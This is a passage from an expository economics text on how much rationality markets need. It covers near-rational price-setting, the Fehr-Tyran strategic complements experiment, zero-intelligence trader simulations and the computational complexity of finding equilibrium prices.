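| 50% | 6.0% | 0.16% |
| All | 6.7% | 0.05% |

If half the firms keep their old prices, each of them loses about 0.16% of its profit, and employment rises by 6%. If the money supply rises by 10% instead, the rise in employment doubles to 12% and the lost profit quadruples to 0.65%.

The last column falls because each firm that keeps its old price reduces what the others lose by keeping theirs. A single firm that kept its price while all its competitors raised theirs by 5% would be charging far too little. When half of them keep their old prices, the average price rises by only 0.5%, and the old price is nearly right. The loss from this mistake is therefore very small only when many firms make it.

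The effect on welfare is much larger than the lost profit. Firms in the example charge 25% more than an extra unit costs them, so small changes in output change welfare roughly in proportion, as in the taxed market. The additional output is worth more than it costs to produce, by about 0.9% of total output, while the inert firms together give up profits of only about 0.03%. A 5% cut in the money supply would reduce employment by about 6% and cause a welfare loss of similar size to this gain.

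*Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* extends the argument to competitive markets. If some firms hire and produce more whenever demand rises, at little cost to themselves, changes in demand can move total output even in an economy where prices would otherwise absorb them. The envelope argument that small movements of this kind should do little harm applies if the economy starts at an efficient point, and Akerlof and Yellen's economy does not.

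### Do independent errors cancel?

A common reply is that people err in both directions, so their mistakes cancel in a large market. Without the tax, the 1,000 buyers in the earlier example face a price of 5, and each buyer's best choice is 5 units. If each instead buys 4 or 6 with equal probability, independently of the others, total sales will usually be within about 60 units of 5,000, so the price will barely move.

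But, as with Becker's random shoppers, surplus is lost even though the total is normal. Someone who buys 4 units would pay 6 for another one, while someone who buys 6 values the last at only 4. On average the mistakes cost 0.50 per buyer, or 2% of the surplus. If everybody had bought 6, the loss would have been 1 per buyer. When the mistakes cancel out, the half of that loss that comes from producing the wrong total disappears, but the half that comes from units going to the wrong buyers remains.

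Adding more buyers does not reduce the remaining half of the loss. Errors of +1 and −1 sum to zero, but each buyer's loss depends on the square of the error, which is 1 in both cases. If each buyer bought 3 units too many or too few, total sales would still be about right, but the loss would be 4.50 per buyer, or 18%. If sellers can supply any quantity at a constant cost of 5, the cancelling of errors does not reduce the loss at all, because producing the wrong total then does no additional harm.

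The errors may not be independent either. Fehr and Tyran (2005) point out in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes* that some mistakes are random, but the best-known biases in judgement run in a consistent direction. They cite a study of a large Dutch charity whose donations rose by roughly 11% in the year after the euro replaced the guilder. A euro was worth 2.20371 guilders, so a donor who counted it as two guilders would have given about 10% more than before. Such rounding errors do not cancel, because everybody rounds the same way.

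Forecasting errors that average out across people can still change the market outcome. Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that each person's forecasts match the theory's predictions. They have often defended this by arguing that forecasts only have to be right on average. Haltiwanger and Waldman (1989), in *Rational Expectations in the Aggregate*, found that assuming only that forecasts are right on average typically leads to systematically different equilibria from assuming rational expectations.

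For example, suppose each farmer who expects a price of p grows p²/5 units, and demand per farmer is again 10 − p. If all of them forecast correctly, the price is 5. Now suppose half of them always expect a price 1 too high and the other half a price 1 too low. Their average forecast is right, but the optimists expand by more than the pessimists cut back, so the price settles at about 4.93. The difference is small here, but adding more farmers does not reduce it.

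### When others correct a mistake and when they follow it

Other people may also respond to a mistake. In *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality*, Haltiwanger and Waldman (1985) studied economies with both sophisticated people, who foresee what everyone will do, and naive people, who do not. They asked which group has a disproportionately large effect on the outcome for its size.

The answer depends on how one person's action affects what is best for others. Actions are strategic substitutes if one person doing more gives others a reason to do less, and strategic complements if it gives them a reason to do more.

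Choosing an uncrowded road is a case of substitutes. Suppose 1,000 commuters can take a bridge or a tunnel, and both take equally long when 500 people use each. If 300 commuters take the bridge out of habit and the other 700 foresee this, 200 of the 700 will take the bridge and 500 the tunnel. Traffic is then the same as if all 1,000 had thought about their choice. The sophisticated commuters can offset the habit completely as long as no more than 500 people have it.

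Setting prices is often a case of complements, because a firm whose competitors charge more can usually charge more too. Suppose that the money supply halves and the equilibrium price falls from 25 to 12.50. Naive firms keep charging 25. Sophisticated firms choose the best price given the average, and that best price rises by z for every 1 that the average price rises. If β is the share of naive firms, the average price ends up above equilibrium by

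12.5β / (1 − (1 − β)z).

Prices are complements when z = 0.8 and substitutes when z = −0.8. When z = 0, the sophisticated firms charge 12.50 whatever the others do.

| Share of naive firms | Excess price, complements | Excess price, no response | Excess price, substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 10.4 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 12.2 | 11.3 | 10.4 |

When a tenth of the firms are naive, the sophisticated firms' responses more than triple the naive firms' effect if prices are complements and nearly halve it if prices are substitutes. The sophisticated firms respond optimally in both cases. With complements, the best reply to competitors who charge too much is to charge nearly as much. The difference between the two cases mostly disappears when nine firms in ten are naive, because few sophisticated firms are left to respond.

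Haltiwanger and Waldman (1989), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements*, applied the question to macroeconomics, where economists had used strategic complements to explain recessions. Prices are strategic complements in Akerlof and Yellen's economy. In the simplified version, a firm that adjusts its price raises it by 0.875% for every 1% rise in the average price. That is why a tenth of the firms, by leaving their prices unchanged, caused about half of the employment effect that would have occurred if every firm had done so.

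In an ordinary market where everyone faces the same price, purchases are substitutes. If some buyers' mistakes raise demand by one unit per head at every price, the price in the earlier market rises from 5 to 5.50, the other buyers cut back, and the quantity per head rises by only half a unit. So the approximation argument is stronger for markets in which people just buy and sell than for those in which firms watch each other's prices. Even in ordinary markets, though, the other buyers' response reduces only the error in the total, and the mistaken buyers still end up with more than they should have.

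### Seventy-six students who set prices

Comparing complements with substitutes is difficult outside a laboratory because markets differ in many other ways. Fehr and Tyran (2007) designed an experiment that varied only whether choices were complements or substitutes (*Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, published in *Econometrica* in 2008).

In the experiment, 76 students at the University of Zurich played in groups of four. Ten groups played a game with complements and nine a game with substitutes. In each of 30 periods, each student chose a price from 1 to 30 and predicted the average price of the other three. They then learned the actual average and their own payoff, which depended on that average and the price they had chosen. Students earned about $28 on average, plus $8 for turning up.

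In one game a player's best price rose with the others' average, and in the other it fell by the same amount. The games were otherwise the same, including their equilibrium prices, equilibrium payoffs and the cost of a given error. The equilibrium also gave everyone the highest possible payoff, so nobody could gain from a price cartel. In an early pilot without this feature, players tried so hard to collude that this alone slowed price adjustment.

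After 15 periods the experimenters halved the money supply, which lowered the average equilibrium price from 25 to 12.50 and left real equilibrium payoffs unchanged. They announced the cut and gave everyone new payoff tables before the next choice. Changing a price cost nothing, so four rational players who expected each other to be rational would have moved to the new equilibrium at once.

Fehr and Tyran expected two habits to interfere. People may stay close to the number they are used to, which is called anchoring, and they may mistake amounts of money for what the money will buy, which is called money illusion. The payoff tables encouraged money illusion by listing nominal payoffs, which were temptingly large when prices were high. Players had to divide these payoffs by the others' average price to find their real earnings.

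| After the shock | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average price in the first period, compared with equilibrium | 6.6 above | 1.2 below |
| Average prediction in the first period, compared with equilibrium | 8.0 above | 0.9 above |
| Players choosing exactly the equilibrium price in the first two periods | 23% | 67% |
| Periods in which prices were significantly out of equilibrium | 8 | 0 |

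With substitutes, 92% of the players chose exactly the equilibrium price by the third period after the shock, but with complements a similar share did so only in the last three of the 15 periods.

Players in both games chose prices that were, on average, very close to the best reply to their own predictions, but those predictions differed between the games. With complements, many players expected the others to stay near the old price, so they stayed near it too. The group took about twelve periods to adjust, even though players were close to optimising given their beliefs.

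In simulations, Fehr and Tyran separated the effect of the players' rationality from the way the game amplifies or dampens mistakes. They assumed that some players were adaptive, expecting the last average price to continue, while the rest foresaw everything. If all four players are adaptive, the game with substitutes and the game with complements both reach the new equilibrium in the twelfth period after the shock. If one of the four is rational, the game with substitutes gets there in the third period, but the game with complements only in the eleventh.

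But no single mix of players could explain both games. The results with substitutes fitted best if one player in four was adaptive, while those with complements fitted best if all four were adaptive after the first period. The experimenters assigned each student to only one game, so the game itself seems to have changed how well people reasoned. After the shock, 49% of the players in the game with substitutes had rational expectations, compared with 26% in the game with complements.

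Fehr and Tyran suggest that people notice a mistake sooner when it is large. If three of the four players are adaptive, one of them may mispredict the others' average by 17 in the game with substitutes but by only 2 in the game with complements. The inert firms in Akerlof and Yellen's economy are like the players in the game with complements, since their competitors' inertia hides most of the cost of their own. A market can therefore consist of people whose individual mistakes are tiny because nearly everyone is making them.

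Other groups received tables of real payoffs, which ruled out money illusion. With complements, prices in these groups were out of equilibrium for four periods instead of eight. Anchoring apparently accounts for the remaining four. With substitutes, the kind of table made no difference.

The experiment is weaker evidence about how large such losses are. Fehr and Tyran made payoffs fall steeply around the best price, so students had a strong reason to find it, and they ask readers to compare the losses in the two games rather than interpret their absolute size. Because the payoffs are steep, the experiment also does not test Akerlof and Yellen's theory, which concerns firms that fail to make the best reply because payoffs are flat. Fehr and Tyran accept that the theory may well apply in that case.

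Experience may help players adjust, but perhaps not quickly. *Limited rationality and the strategic environment* repeated the pricing game with complements and several identical shocks. Players did not adjust immediately to the first shock or to those that followed soon after, and occasionally bringing in inexperienced players slowed the others' adjustment.

Fehr and Tyran (2005) describe two related experiments that show how much people's beliefs about one another matter. In one, a similar shock cut players' incomes by about half while prices were out of equilibrium. When each student instead faced three computers, and knew that the computers would reply optimally, prices adjusted quickly. So most students were not confused themselves, but they expected others to be, and with complements that was enough to keep their prices high.

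The other experiment had two stable equilibria, one of which gave everyone a higher real payoff. Groups that saw real payoffs soon reached it. Groups that saw nominal payoffs drifted to the worse equilibrium, where prices and nominal payoffs were higher. Several players charged very low prices for a few periods to pull their group back, but they lost money and gave up. Once everyone was in the worse equilibrium, no single player could gain by leaving.

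### When the inference is valid

Even one mistaken consumer can prevent a market from being exactly efficient. *Irrationality-proofness* (Mandler, 2013) shows that a weaker property holds however many consumers are mistaken: the rational people in a market could not make some of themselves better off and none worse off by withdrawing and trading only what they own among themselves. It also shows that production can remain fully efficient when some firms behave irrationally, provided that the rational firms can make anything the irrational ones can and that production has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output. Competition then leaves a wasteful firm no profits to cover its waste. But government compensation payments can keep such a firm in business, and consumers face no comparable competitive pressure.

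For consumers, the question is how large the loss is. In the market with 1,000 buyers, a single formula covers all the cases. Let m be the average amount by which buyers fall short of their best purchase, counted as negative if they buy too much. Let v be the average of the squared errors, and t the gap between what buyers would pay for one more unit and what it costs to make. The loss per buyer is

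t × m + v/2 + m²/2.

The first term measures worthwhile trades that nobody makes because a tax or a monopoly has already reduced the quantity. The term v/2 is what buyers lose by holding the wrong amounts, and m²/2 is the additional loss when sellers produce the wrong total.

| Error | Loss per buyer without the tax | Loss per buyer with the tax (t = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone buys 1 too little | 1 | 3 |
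| Everyone buys 1 too much | 1 | −1 (a gain) |
| Half buy 1 too little, half 1 too much | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Approximately rational people produce an approximately efficient market if all three terms are small. For v to be small, each person's errors must be small, not just average out across people. Payoffs must also be smooth, because the number that multiplies v is much larger where a slightly wrong choice is nearly worthless.

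For m to be small, errors must not lean in one direction, and other people's responses must not magnify them. Independent mistakes meet this condition in a market where actions are substitutes, but a rule of thumb shared by firms that follow each other's prices does not. If m is not close to zero, t has to be, meaning that buyers pay roughly what the last unit costs society to make.

People's choices must also be nearly optimal given what others actually do. The students who kept their prices high made good choices given what they expected others to do, but their expectations were wrong. Similarly, buyers who misread prices choose sensibly for the prices they think they face. Finally, the market has to get near an equilibrium, and near a good one if there are several. Even an approximate equilibrium can be hard to compute.

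A vegetable market probably comes close to meeting these conditions. Its customers buy small amounts often, at prices they can see, and a household that buys too many carrots this week raises the price only slightly for other customers. Firms deciding whether to cut their prices in a recession don't meet most of the conditions. They make the same mistakes, their competitors have good reason to copy them, and their customers already pay more than an extra unit costs to make.

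## How little rationality a simple market needs: human and simulated traders

Laboratory markets allow a stricter test of how well people have to choose, because experimenters can replace the people with computer programs that do not think.

### Markets of people

Edward Chamberlin published an early market experiment in 1948. Buyers and sellers met at random, haggled in private and sometimes made a deal. According to Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, prices were volatile and the traders realised only part of the available surplus. In the market with four buyers and four sellers, buyer 10 might meet seller 7 first and agree on a price of 8.50.

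In experiments published in 1962, Vernon Smith replaced the private haggling with a continuous double auction. Buyers could announce bids and sellers could announce asks at any moment, everybody could see the quotes and trades, and a trade took place as soon as somebody accepted a quote. Traders still did not know each other's values or costs. Prices quickly approached the competitive equilibrium, and the surplus came close to the maximum. In the small market, seller 7 would now have to ask for 8.50 in public, where sellers 1, 3 and 5 could undercut him.

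Economists have repeated this experiment many times. *Competitive Market Behavior* (Ikica, Jantschgi and colleagues, 2023) reports on 104 such markets, with more than 1,700 participants and over 80,000 bids and asks. Prices converged to equilibrium after a few trading periods, typically from below, partly because buyers at first bargained more aggressively than sellers.

A small price error of this kind loses little surplus but can shift a lot of money between buyers and sellers. In the market from the previous section, demand follows p = 10 − q and supply follows p = q. At the equilibrium price of 5, buyers and sellers gain 12.50 each. At a price of 4.50, sellers supply only 4.5 units, which loses just 1% of the surplus, but buyers now gain 14.63 and sellers 10.13. Gjerstad (2006), in *The Competitive Market Paradox*, found this pattern in 58 sessions with people, computer programs or a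 mixture of both. Average efficiency was 99.5%, yet one side often did much better than the other. He varied how quickly the programs made new offers and showed that the more patient side got the better price.

### When a trader can move the price

The first welfare theorem assumes that nobody can influence the price, and double auctions with only a few traders on each side seem to violate that assumption. In *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction*, Kimbrough and Smyth (2018) looked for the point at which the violation starts to matter.

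Four buyers and four sellers each traded several units. Every unit was worth $17.70 to any buyer and cost any seller $15.40, and each trader received a commission of $0.25 per unit. When buyers want more units than sellers have, the equilibrium price is $17.70 and sellers get the whole gain apart from the buyers' commission. When sellers have more units than buyers want, the equilibrium price is $15.40 and buyers get the whole gain apart from the sellers' commission.

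In one version, buyers wanted 16 units and sellers had 11. If a buyer who wanted four units bought none, the other buyers would still want 12, so the equilibrium price would not move. In another version, buyers wanted 16 and sellers had 15. If a buyer bought only two of her four units, demand would fall to 14 and the equilibrium price would drop to $15.40. She would then earn $5.10 on two units, compared with $1.00 on four units at the old price. Kimbrough and Smyth also ran mirror-image versions in which sellers had the spare units.

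| Spare units | Equilibrium price | Average price in the fifth and last period | Share of the possible surplus, all periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 on the buyers' side | $17.70 | $17.76 | 98.6% |
| 1 on the buyers' side | $17.70 | $16.80 | 91.3% |
| 5 on the sellers' side | $15.40 | $15.44 | 89.1% |
| 1 on the sellers' side | $15.40 | $15.61 | 90.7% |

With five spare units, prices ended very close to equilibrium. With one spare unit on the buyers' side, only 5 of 274 trades were at or above the equilibrium price. The efficiency figures are less clear because the 89.1% includes one period in which nobody in one group traded.

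All the traders in the table knew everybody's values and costs. In four early experiments by Smith, markets did not converge reliably when traders had this complete information, perhaps because people who could see how lopsided the equilibrium was held out for a fairer price. Kimbrough and Smyth found that complete information did not prevent convergence. When they hid the values and costs again but kept the single spare unit, prices still stayed away from equilibrium, which suggests that the cause was the traders' power over the price.

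But they saw little sign that individual buyers were deliberately holding back units. A simpler explanation may be that a buyer who haggles runs little risk when only one unit of demand will go unmet. Either way, something other than the traders' skill brought prices to equilibrium in the versions with five spare units. Skilled bargainers did worse by the theory's standard once hard bargaining was likely to be profitable.

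### Traders who bid at random

Sunder's experiments with trading programs grew out of the stock market crash of 1987, which many commentators blamed on computerised trading. He doubted this and set up a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University. His students first traded by hand, in a market with six buyers and six sellers where theory predicted a price between $82 and $86. Prices soon settled in the low eighties. The students then wrote programs to trade for them. Prices in this market started near $100 and ended in the predicted range, but were more volatile than when the students traded by hand.

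The students wanted to compete against a program written by their teachers, so Gode and Sunder wrote one with a single line of code. A seller asked for a random price between her cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and his value. Twelve copies of this program traded with one another. Their prices varied more than the students' but also came near the equilibrium. Allocative efficiency was about 99%, virtually the same as the students', and Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug.

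Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, reported the full comparison. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, describes the rules:

- Twelve traders took part in each of five markets, which differed in their supply and demand.
- A trader with several units had to trade the most valuable or the cheapest one first.
- Each bid or ask was for one unit, and a new quote had to improve on the best one so far.
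- When a bid and an ask crossed, the trade took place at the price of the earlier quote.
- Every trade cancelled all the other quotes.

Business students traded for four minutes at a time and the programs for 30 seconds, with the computer picking at random which program would quote next. Some programs obeyed the no-loss rule, while others drew any price from 1 to 200, whatever their value or cost.

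The students and the programs with the no-loss rule both achieved efficiencies close to 99%. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (Niu and Parsons, 2009) gives average efficiencies of 90.0%, 90.0%, 76.7%, 48.8% and 86.0% in the five markets for programs without the rule.

The market with four buyers and four sellers suggests why those figures vary so much. Traders who ignore their own values and costs will eventually trade every unit. The surplus is then 12, or 80% of the maximum, whoever trades with whom. If the seller with a cost of 7 had a cost of 14 instead, the surplus would be 5, or 33%. So the efficiency of a market without the no-loss rule depends mostly on how bad the worst trades are.

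### Why random bids do so well

Even when everyone bids at random, the market's rules favour the traders with the most to gain. The no-loss rule lets buyer 10, who values the unit at 10, bid anything up to 10, while buyer 4 can bid only up to 4. If both pick a price at random within their limits, buyer 4 makes the higher bid only one time in five. The trading rules then give the unit to the higher bidder.

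Gode and Sunder calculated how inefficient random bidding can be. Suppose a single seller has one unit that costs her nothing. One buyer values it at 1, and very many others value it at β, less than 1. Each buyer makes one random bid between zero and their own value, and the highest bid wins.

1. With so many of the others bidding, one of them almost certainly bids very close to β.
2. The buyer who values the unit at 1 wins only if her bid is above β, which has probability 1 − β. The surplus is then 1.
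3. Otherwise, with probability β, one of the others wins and the surplus is β.

The expected efficiency is therefore

(1 − β) × 1 + β × β = 1 − β + β².

This is lowest when β is one half, where it equals 75%. A wrong buyer who values the unit at 0.1 causes a large loss but seldom wins, while one who values it at 0.9 usually wins but causes only a small loss. Gode and Sunder (1997) show that larger losses are less likely, although no individual trader weighs the size of a loss against its probability.

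The bound needs both the no-loss rule and the rule that the highest bid wins. If the unit goes to a bidder picked at random, one of the many others almost always gets it, and the efficiency is β. The same happens if the highest bid wins but everyone bids at random between 0 and 1.

| What the other buyers think the unit is worth (β) | Efficiency with only one of the two rules | Efficiency with both rules |
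|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 81% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 81% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 91% |

Efficiency is higher with fewer rivals. A single rival who values the unit at 0.5 wins a quarter of the time, so expected efficiency is 87.5%.

Further rules raise the minimum expected efficiency. If sellers also quote prices, a wrong buyer can get the unit only when his bid exceeds both the right buyer's bid and the seller's ask, and Sunder puts the minimum at 81%. That figure assumes that traders can try again. If a lone buyer with a value of 1 and a lone seller with a cost of 0 each name one random price between 0 and 1, they fail to trade half the time. Their chance of a deal rises to 75% with two attempts and 97% with five.

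Collecting many quotes before matching the best ones also helps, because a wrong buyer then can't win just by being early. An auction that matches quotes as they arrive loses some efficiency but finds a price sooner. Publishing the quotes helps too, since the right traders can outbid the wrong ones more quickly.

A rule that Gode and Sunder adopted for convenience also turned out to matter. Each trade cancelled all outstanding quotes, so the programs had to keep drawing new prices. People notice when they have made a hopeless offer and change it, but random traders change their offers only when the rules force them to.

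These minimums are for the least favourable markets. In Gode and Sunder's five markets, the right traders had more than one chance to trade and the number of wrong ones was finite, so efficiencies close to 99% are compatible with a minimum of 81%.

### Is the no-loss rule part of the market?

Gode and Sunder described the no-loss rule as a budget constraint that the market imposes on traders. They wrote that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, "independent of traders' motivation, intelligence, or learning". If they are right, the experiment supports the view that prices and constraints, rather than optimising traders, make markets efficient. It also extends Becker's argument about random shoppers from demand to the gains from trade.

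Gjerstad and Shachat object that the no-loss rule is not a budget constraint. A buyer with 50 in her wallet can pay up to 50, and an auctioneer has good reason to reject a higher bid. But if the good is worth only 10 to her, she can still afford to bid 30. Her budget would enforce the no-loss rule only if she never arrived with more money than the good was worth to her. To guarantee that, the organisers would have to interrogate buyers about their values, search them and confiscate the excess. The rule is therefore a restriction on behaviour, namely individual rationality. Since the programs that obeyed it did well and the others did badly, Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the efficiency comes from the traders' behaviour as well as the market's structure.

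Kimbrough and Smyth's experiment supports them on the facts, because its rules allowed people to trade at a loss and some did. In one session, buyers paid $19 and $20 for units worth $17.70 to them, and in another a seller accepted $5 for a unit that had cost $15.40. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, mentions an auction experiment from 1987 that had a genuine budget constraint. Participants could bid more than an item was worth to them, and they had to leave only when their starting capital was gone.

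In his later account, Sunder concedes that the no-loss rule is a weak form of individual rationality, and he assumes that traders "have the judgment to avoid losses". But he considers the rule so weak that it is almost indistinguishable from the requirement that traders pay what they owe.

The strength of this reply depends on who is trading. A wholesaler who keeps buying at 7 what she can only sell for 4 runs out of money, and her creditors will stop her if her own judgment does not. Participants in a laboratory are in a similar position, because the experimenter buys their units at a fixed value. Somebody who pays 7 for a lunch that is worth only 4 to her can go on doing so for years, because the difference never shows up as a financial loss. Consumers therefore have to rely on their own judgment to follow the no-loss rule.

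Gjerstad and Shachat in turn go too far when they say that individual rationality is both necessary and sufficient for a Pareto-efficient result. They rely on the theorem by Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter, in which people can keep revising the allocation until nothing is left to gain, but in these auctions a buyer who has bought a unit keeps it. Tubaro gives an example with five buyers' units worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 and five sellers' units costing 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. If the unit worth 10 is matched with the one costing 9, the unit worth 8 with the one costing 7, and so on, nobody makes a loss. Each trade gains 1, so the total is 5 out of a possible 15, an efficiency of 33%. The priority for high bids and low asks makes this outcome unlikely in a double auction.

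Each side is therefore right about half of the result. Gode and Sunder's comparison varied the traders' behaviour but kept the trading rules fixed, so it could show that the no-loss rule mattered but not that the trading rules did. Their later work varied the trading rules and showed that they mattered too. Neither experiment required any trader to look for the best available deal.

Tubaro finds a second piece of rationality in the set-up. The programs had to trade their best unit first, which the rules of a double auction don't require. She illustrates the rationality involved with an example from the nineteenth-century French engineer Jules Dupuit. A household values its first two hectolitres of water at 50 francs each, for personal needs, the next two at 20 for scrubbing the house, the next six at 10 for the garden, and the last eighty at 1 for a fountain. People who buy in this order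 have ranked their needs and act on the ranking. Someone who bought at random might fill the fountain first and go without water for personal needs.

This assumption is probably not essential to the efficiency result, since Gode and Sunder report similar results when each trader had only one unit. But it requires the traders to know more. Tubaro concludes that the traders' behaviour lies somewhere between optimising and having no intelligence, since they accept any improvement but never look for the largest one.

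### Whether prices converge

Gjerstad and Shachat's second objection concerns prices. Gode and Sunder claimed that prices in their random markets converge to equilibrium, and within a trading period they do tend to move closer to it. The small market shows why. At first, a trade can happen at any price from 1 to 10. Suppose that buyers 10 and 8 then buy from sellers 1 and 3. The only trade left that avoids a loss is between buyer 6 and seller 5, at a price from 5 to 6, which is the equilibrium range. The traders have learned nothing, so when the next period opens with fresh units, prices can again fall anywhere from 1 to 10.

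Gjerstad and Shachat report that the median standard deviation of prices within a period was 8.53 in simulations with random traders and 1.70 in markets of people who had already traded for five periods. They ask whether anyone would call a grain market settled if the first contract of the day sold for $624, the next for $371, a later one for $736 and the last for $514, close to the equilibrium, with a similar pattern day after day.

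The results of zero-intelligence trading models also depend on traded units leaving the market. In her paper subtitled *The contribution of zero-intelligence agent trading models*, Tubaro cites a 2002 experiment by Brewer and co-authors, who replaced every traded unit with a new one so that supply and demand never changed. Prices among random traders then showed no tendency towards equilibrium.

Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that even the average price of random traders' deals can differ from equilibrium when supply and demand are not symmetric, and that a probability calculation can predict the difference. Suppose every buyer values the good at 10, every seller has a cost of 5, and there are more sellers than buyers. The equilibrium price is 5, because sellers who would otherwise be left over undercut any higher price. But random sellers never ask for less than 5,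 and random buyers bid anything up to 10. If one random bid meets one random ask at a time, and they trade at the earlier quote whenever they cross, the average price is 7.50, however many spare sellers there are. In Kimbrough and Smyth's market, which had the same shape and five spare units on the sellers' side, human traders ended up within a few cents of the equilibrium.

In this example, random traders still realise the whole surplus if they keep trading until every buyer has bought, because each trade adds 5 to the surplus at any price. Reaching the right price requires more of the traders than getting the goods to the right people.

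Simulated traders do not need much rationality to produce results close to those of human traders. Cliff and Bruten gave their programs elementary machine learning and got results significantly closer to people's than those of programs without it. *Price Formation in Double Auctions* (Gjerstad and Dickhaut, 1995) proposes a rule under which traders look at which recent bids and asks were accepted and estimate the chance that a new offer will be. They then make the offer with the highest expected gain. Suppose a seller has a cost of 85 and estimates that buyers would accept an ask of 90 nine times in ten, 95 six times in ten and 100 twice in ten. Her expected gains are 4.50, 6 and 3, so she asks for 95. A version of this rule produced a median standard deviation of 1.74, practically the same as people's 1.70.

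This seller does optimise in a small way. She picks the best of a short list of prices, using a rough estimate based on the last dozen trades. She knows nothing about other traders' values or costs and does not consider how they will react to her. This takes far less rationality than the theory of the perfectly rational bidder, which assumes that everybody has correct beliefs about everybody else's strategy, but more than refusing to trade at a loss.

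Random bidding may still be a fair description of how people begin. Ladley reports a 1996 comparison by Cason and Friedman in which random traders predicted the order of trades and the results of inexperienced participants rather well, although none of the three models tested explained price formation adequately. Random traders also reproduce some unexpected effects of price controls. In theory, a price ceiling above the equilibrium price changes nothing, but in laboratory markets it does change prices. Gode and Sunder found five of seven such effects in simulations with random traders, for whom a ceiling only removes some of the prices they might have drawn. Among people, the effect on prices disappears if the experimenter introduces the ceiling after the market has settled, presumably because they have already learned what to expect.

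### What allocative efficiency leaves out

Even when random traders realise nearly all the surplus, their erratic prices affect who gets it, which allocative efficiency does not measure. In the earlier example, buyer 10 paid 9 to seller 5, buyer 8 paid 4 to seller 3 and buyer 6 paid 2 to seller 1. Allocative efficiency was 100%, but buyer 10 and seller 1 gained only 1 each, compared with 4.50 each at a common price of 5.50.

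Gode and Sunder measured this with profit dispersion, the square root of the average squared gap between each trader's actual profit and their equilibrium profit. In the example, it is 2.59, although the average trader gains only 1.88. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) notes that Gode and Sunder found greater profit dispersion among random traders with the no-loss rule than among people. According to Ladley, people's profits also moved slightly closer to equilibrium from one period to the next, while the random traders' did not, so memory or strategy probably explains the difference.

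Prices also guide decisions outside the auction. Hayek's users of tin economise when the price rises, but they could not do so sensibly if the price doubled and halved several times a day for no reason. Gjerstad and Shachat point out that prices determine what sellers earn while the market adjusts to a shock, which affects how much capacity firms build and therefore later supply. A laboratory market with fixed costs and values leaves out the loss from decisions based on erratic prices, so 99% efficiency there may overstate how well an economy would do with random traders.

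Linked markets can also require more of traders. Sunder reports that the results carry over to these markets, but that efficiency declines if traders hold stocks between one market and the next. That makes sense because the no-loss rule is easy to follow only when traders already know what a unit is worth. A dealer who buys in one market to sell in another has to forecast the second price to judge whether she is making a loss.

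Tubaro recalls Dupuit's objection to an example by the economist Jean-Baptiste Say, in which a working-class family spends 30 sous a week on meat whether a pound costs 10 sous or 15. Dupuit doubted that the family would keep spending the same amount, because that would depend on what it ate in place of the meat it gave up.

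## Whether a market can compute what its members cannot

The laboratory markets with human and random traders mostly dealt in one good at a time. In a whole economy, the price of tea affects how much milk people buy, which affects dairy farmers' incomes and so how much tea the farmers buy. Equilibrium prices have to balance all these markets at once. Computer scientists have asked how long it takes to find such prices, and some of their answers cast doubt on the textbook view even if everyone chooses perfectly.

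### Fast methods, slow methods and open questions

Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a fast method. For 100 products, n³ is a million steps, which a laptop finishes almost instantly, while checking all 2<sup>100</sup> combinations would take about 10<sup>30</sup> steps.

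NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast method can check a proposed solution, whether or not a fast method can find one. The hardest problems in NP, such as the gadget buyer's problem, are NP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for all of NP. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as these. The budget problem is NP-hard when goods come in whole units.

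Nobody has proved that such problems need slow methods. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a post of 3 December 2026 on the blog Computational Complexity, that whether P equals NP is now the biggest open problem in mathematics. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs about a related mathematical problem in November. These proofs leave the P versus NP question open. Most computer scientists, including Fortnow, believe that P and NP differ, but he points out that existing programs may still work well on the cases people care about. If P equals NP, a method that is fast in theory might still be too slow to use.

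An OpenAI model refuted a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, in October 2026. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem about satisfying a list of logical conditions, grows exponentially with the number of variables. The refutation does not help shoppers. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the method offers nothing new for Subset Sum, a close relative of the budget problem. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the method tries every possibility on any input that would fit in a computer's memory. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists a separate OpenAI result that reduces the time for Subset Sum with n items from about 2<sup>0.5n</sup> to 2<sup>0.49n</sup> steps. For 100 items, that halves a task of about 10<sup>15</sup> steps.

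Equilibrium problems need a different complexity class because, under standard conditions, an equilibrium always exists. Asking whether there is one is therefore trivial, and the difficulty lies in finding it. The search is like walking through a building with 2<sup>100</sup> rooms joined by one-way doors. Each room has at most one door in and one door out, and a short calculation tells you which rooms come before and after it. You start in a room with a door out but none in. You can never return to a room you have left, so if you keep walking you must eventually reach a dead end. But you may pass through nearly every room first, and nobody knows a reliable shortcut. PPAD is the class of search problems that amount to finding another end in such a building, and the hardest problems in the class are called PPAD-complete.

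If P equals NP, problems in PPAD are easy too, but they might be easy even if P and NP differ. A proof that an equilibrium is PPAD-hard to find is therefore weaker evidence of difficulty than a proof of NP-hardness.

These classes all describe the worst case, so most instances people meet may still be easy, as the budget problem is for the student on $25,000 a year.

### Why a market might never find its prices

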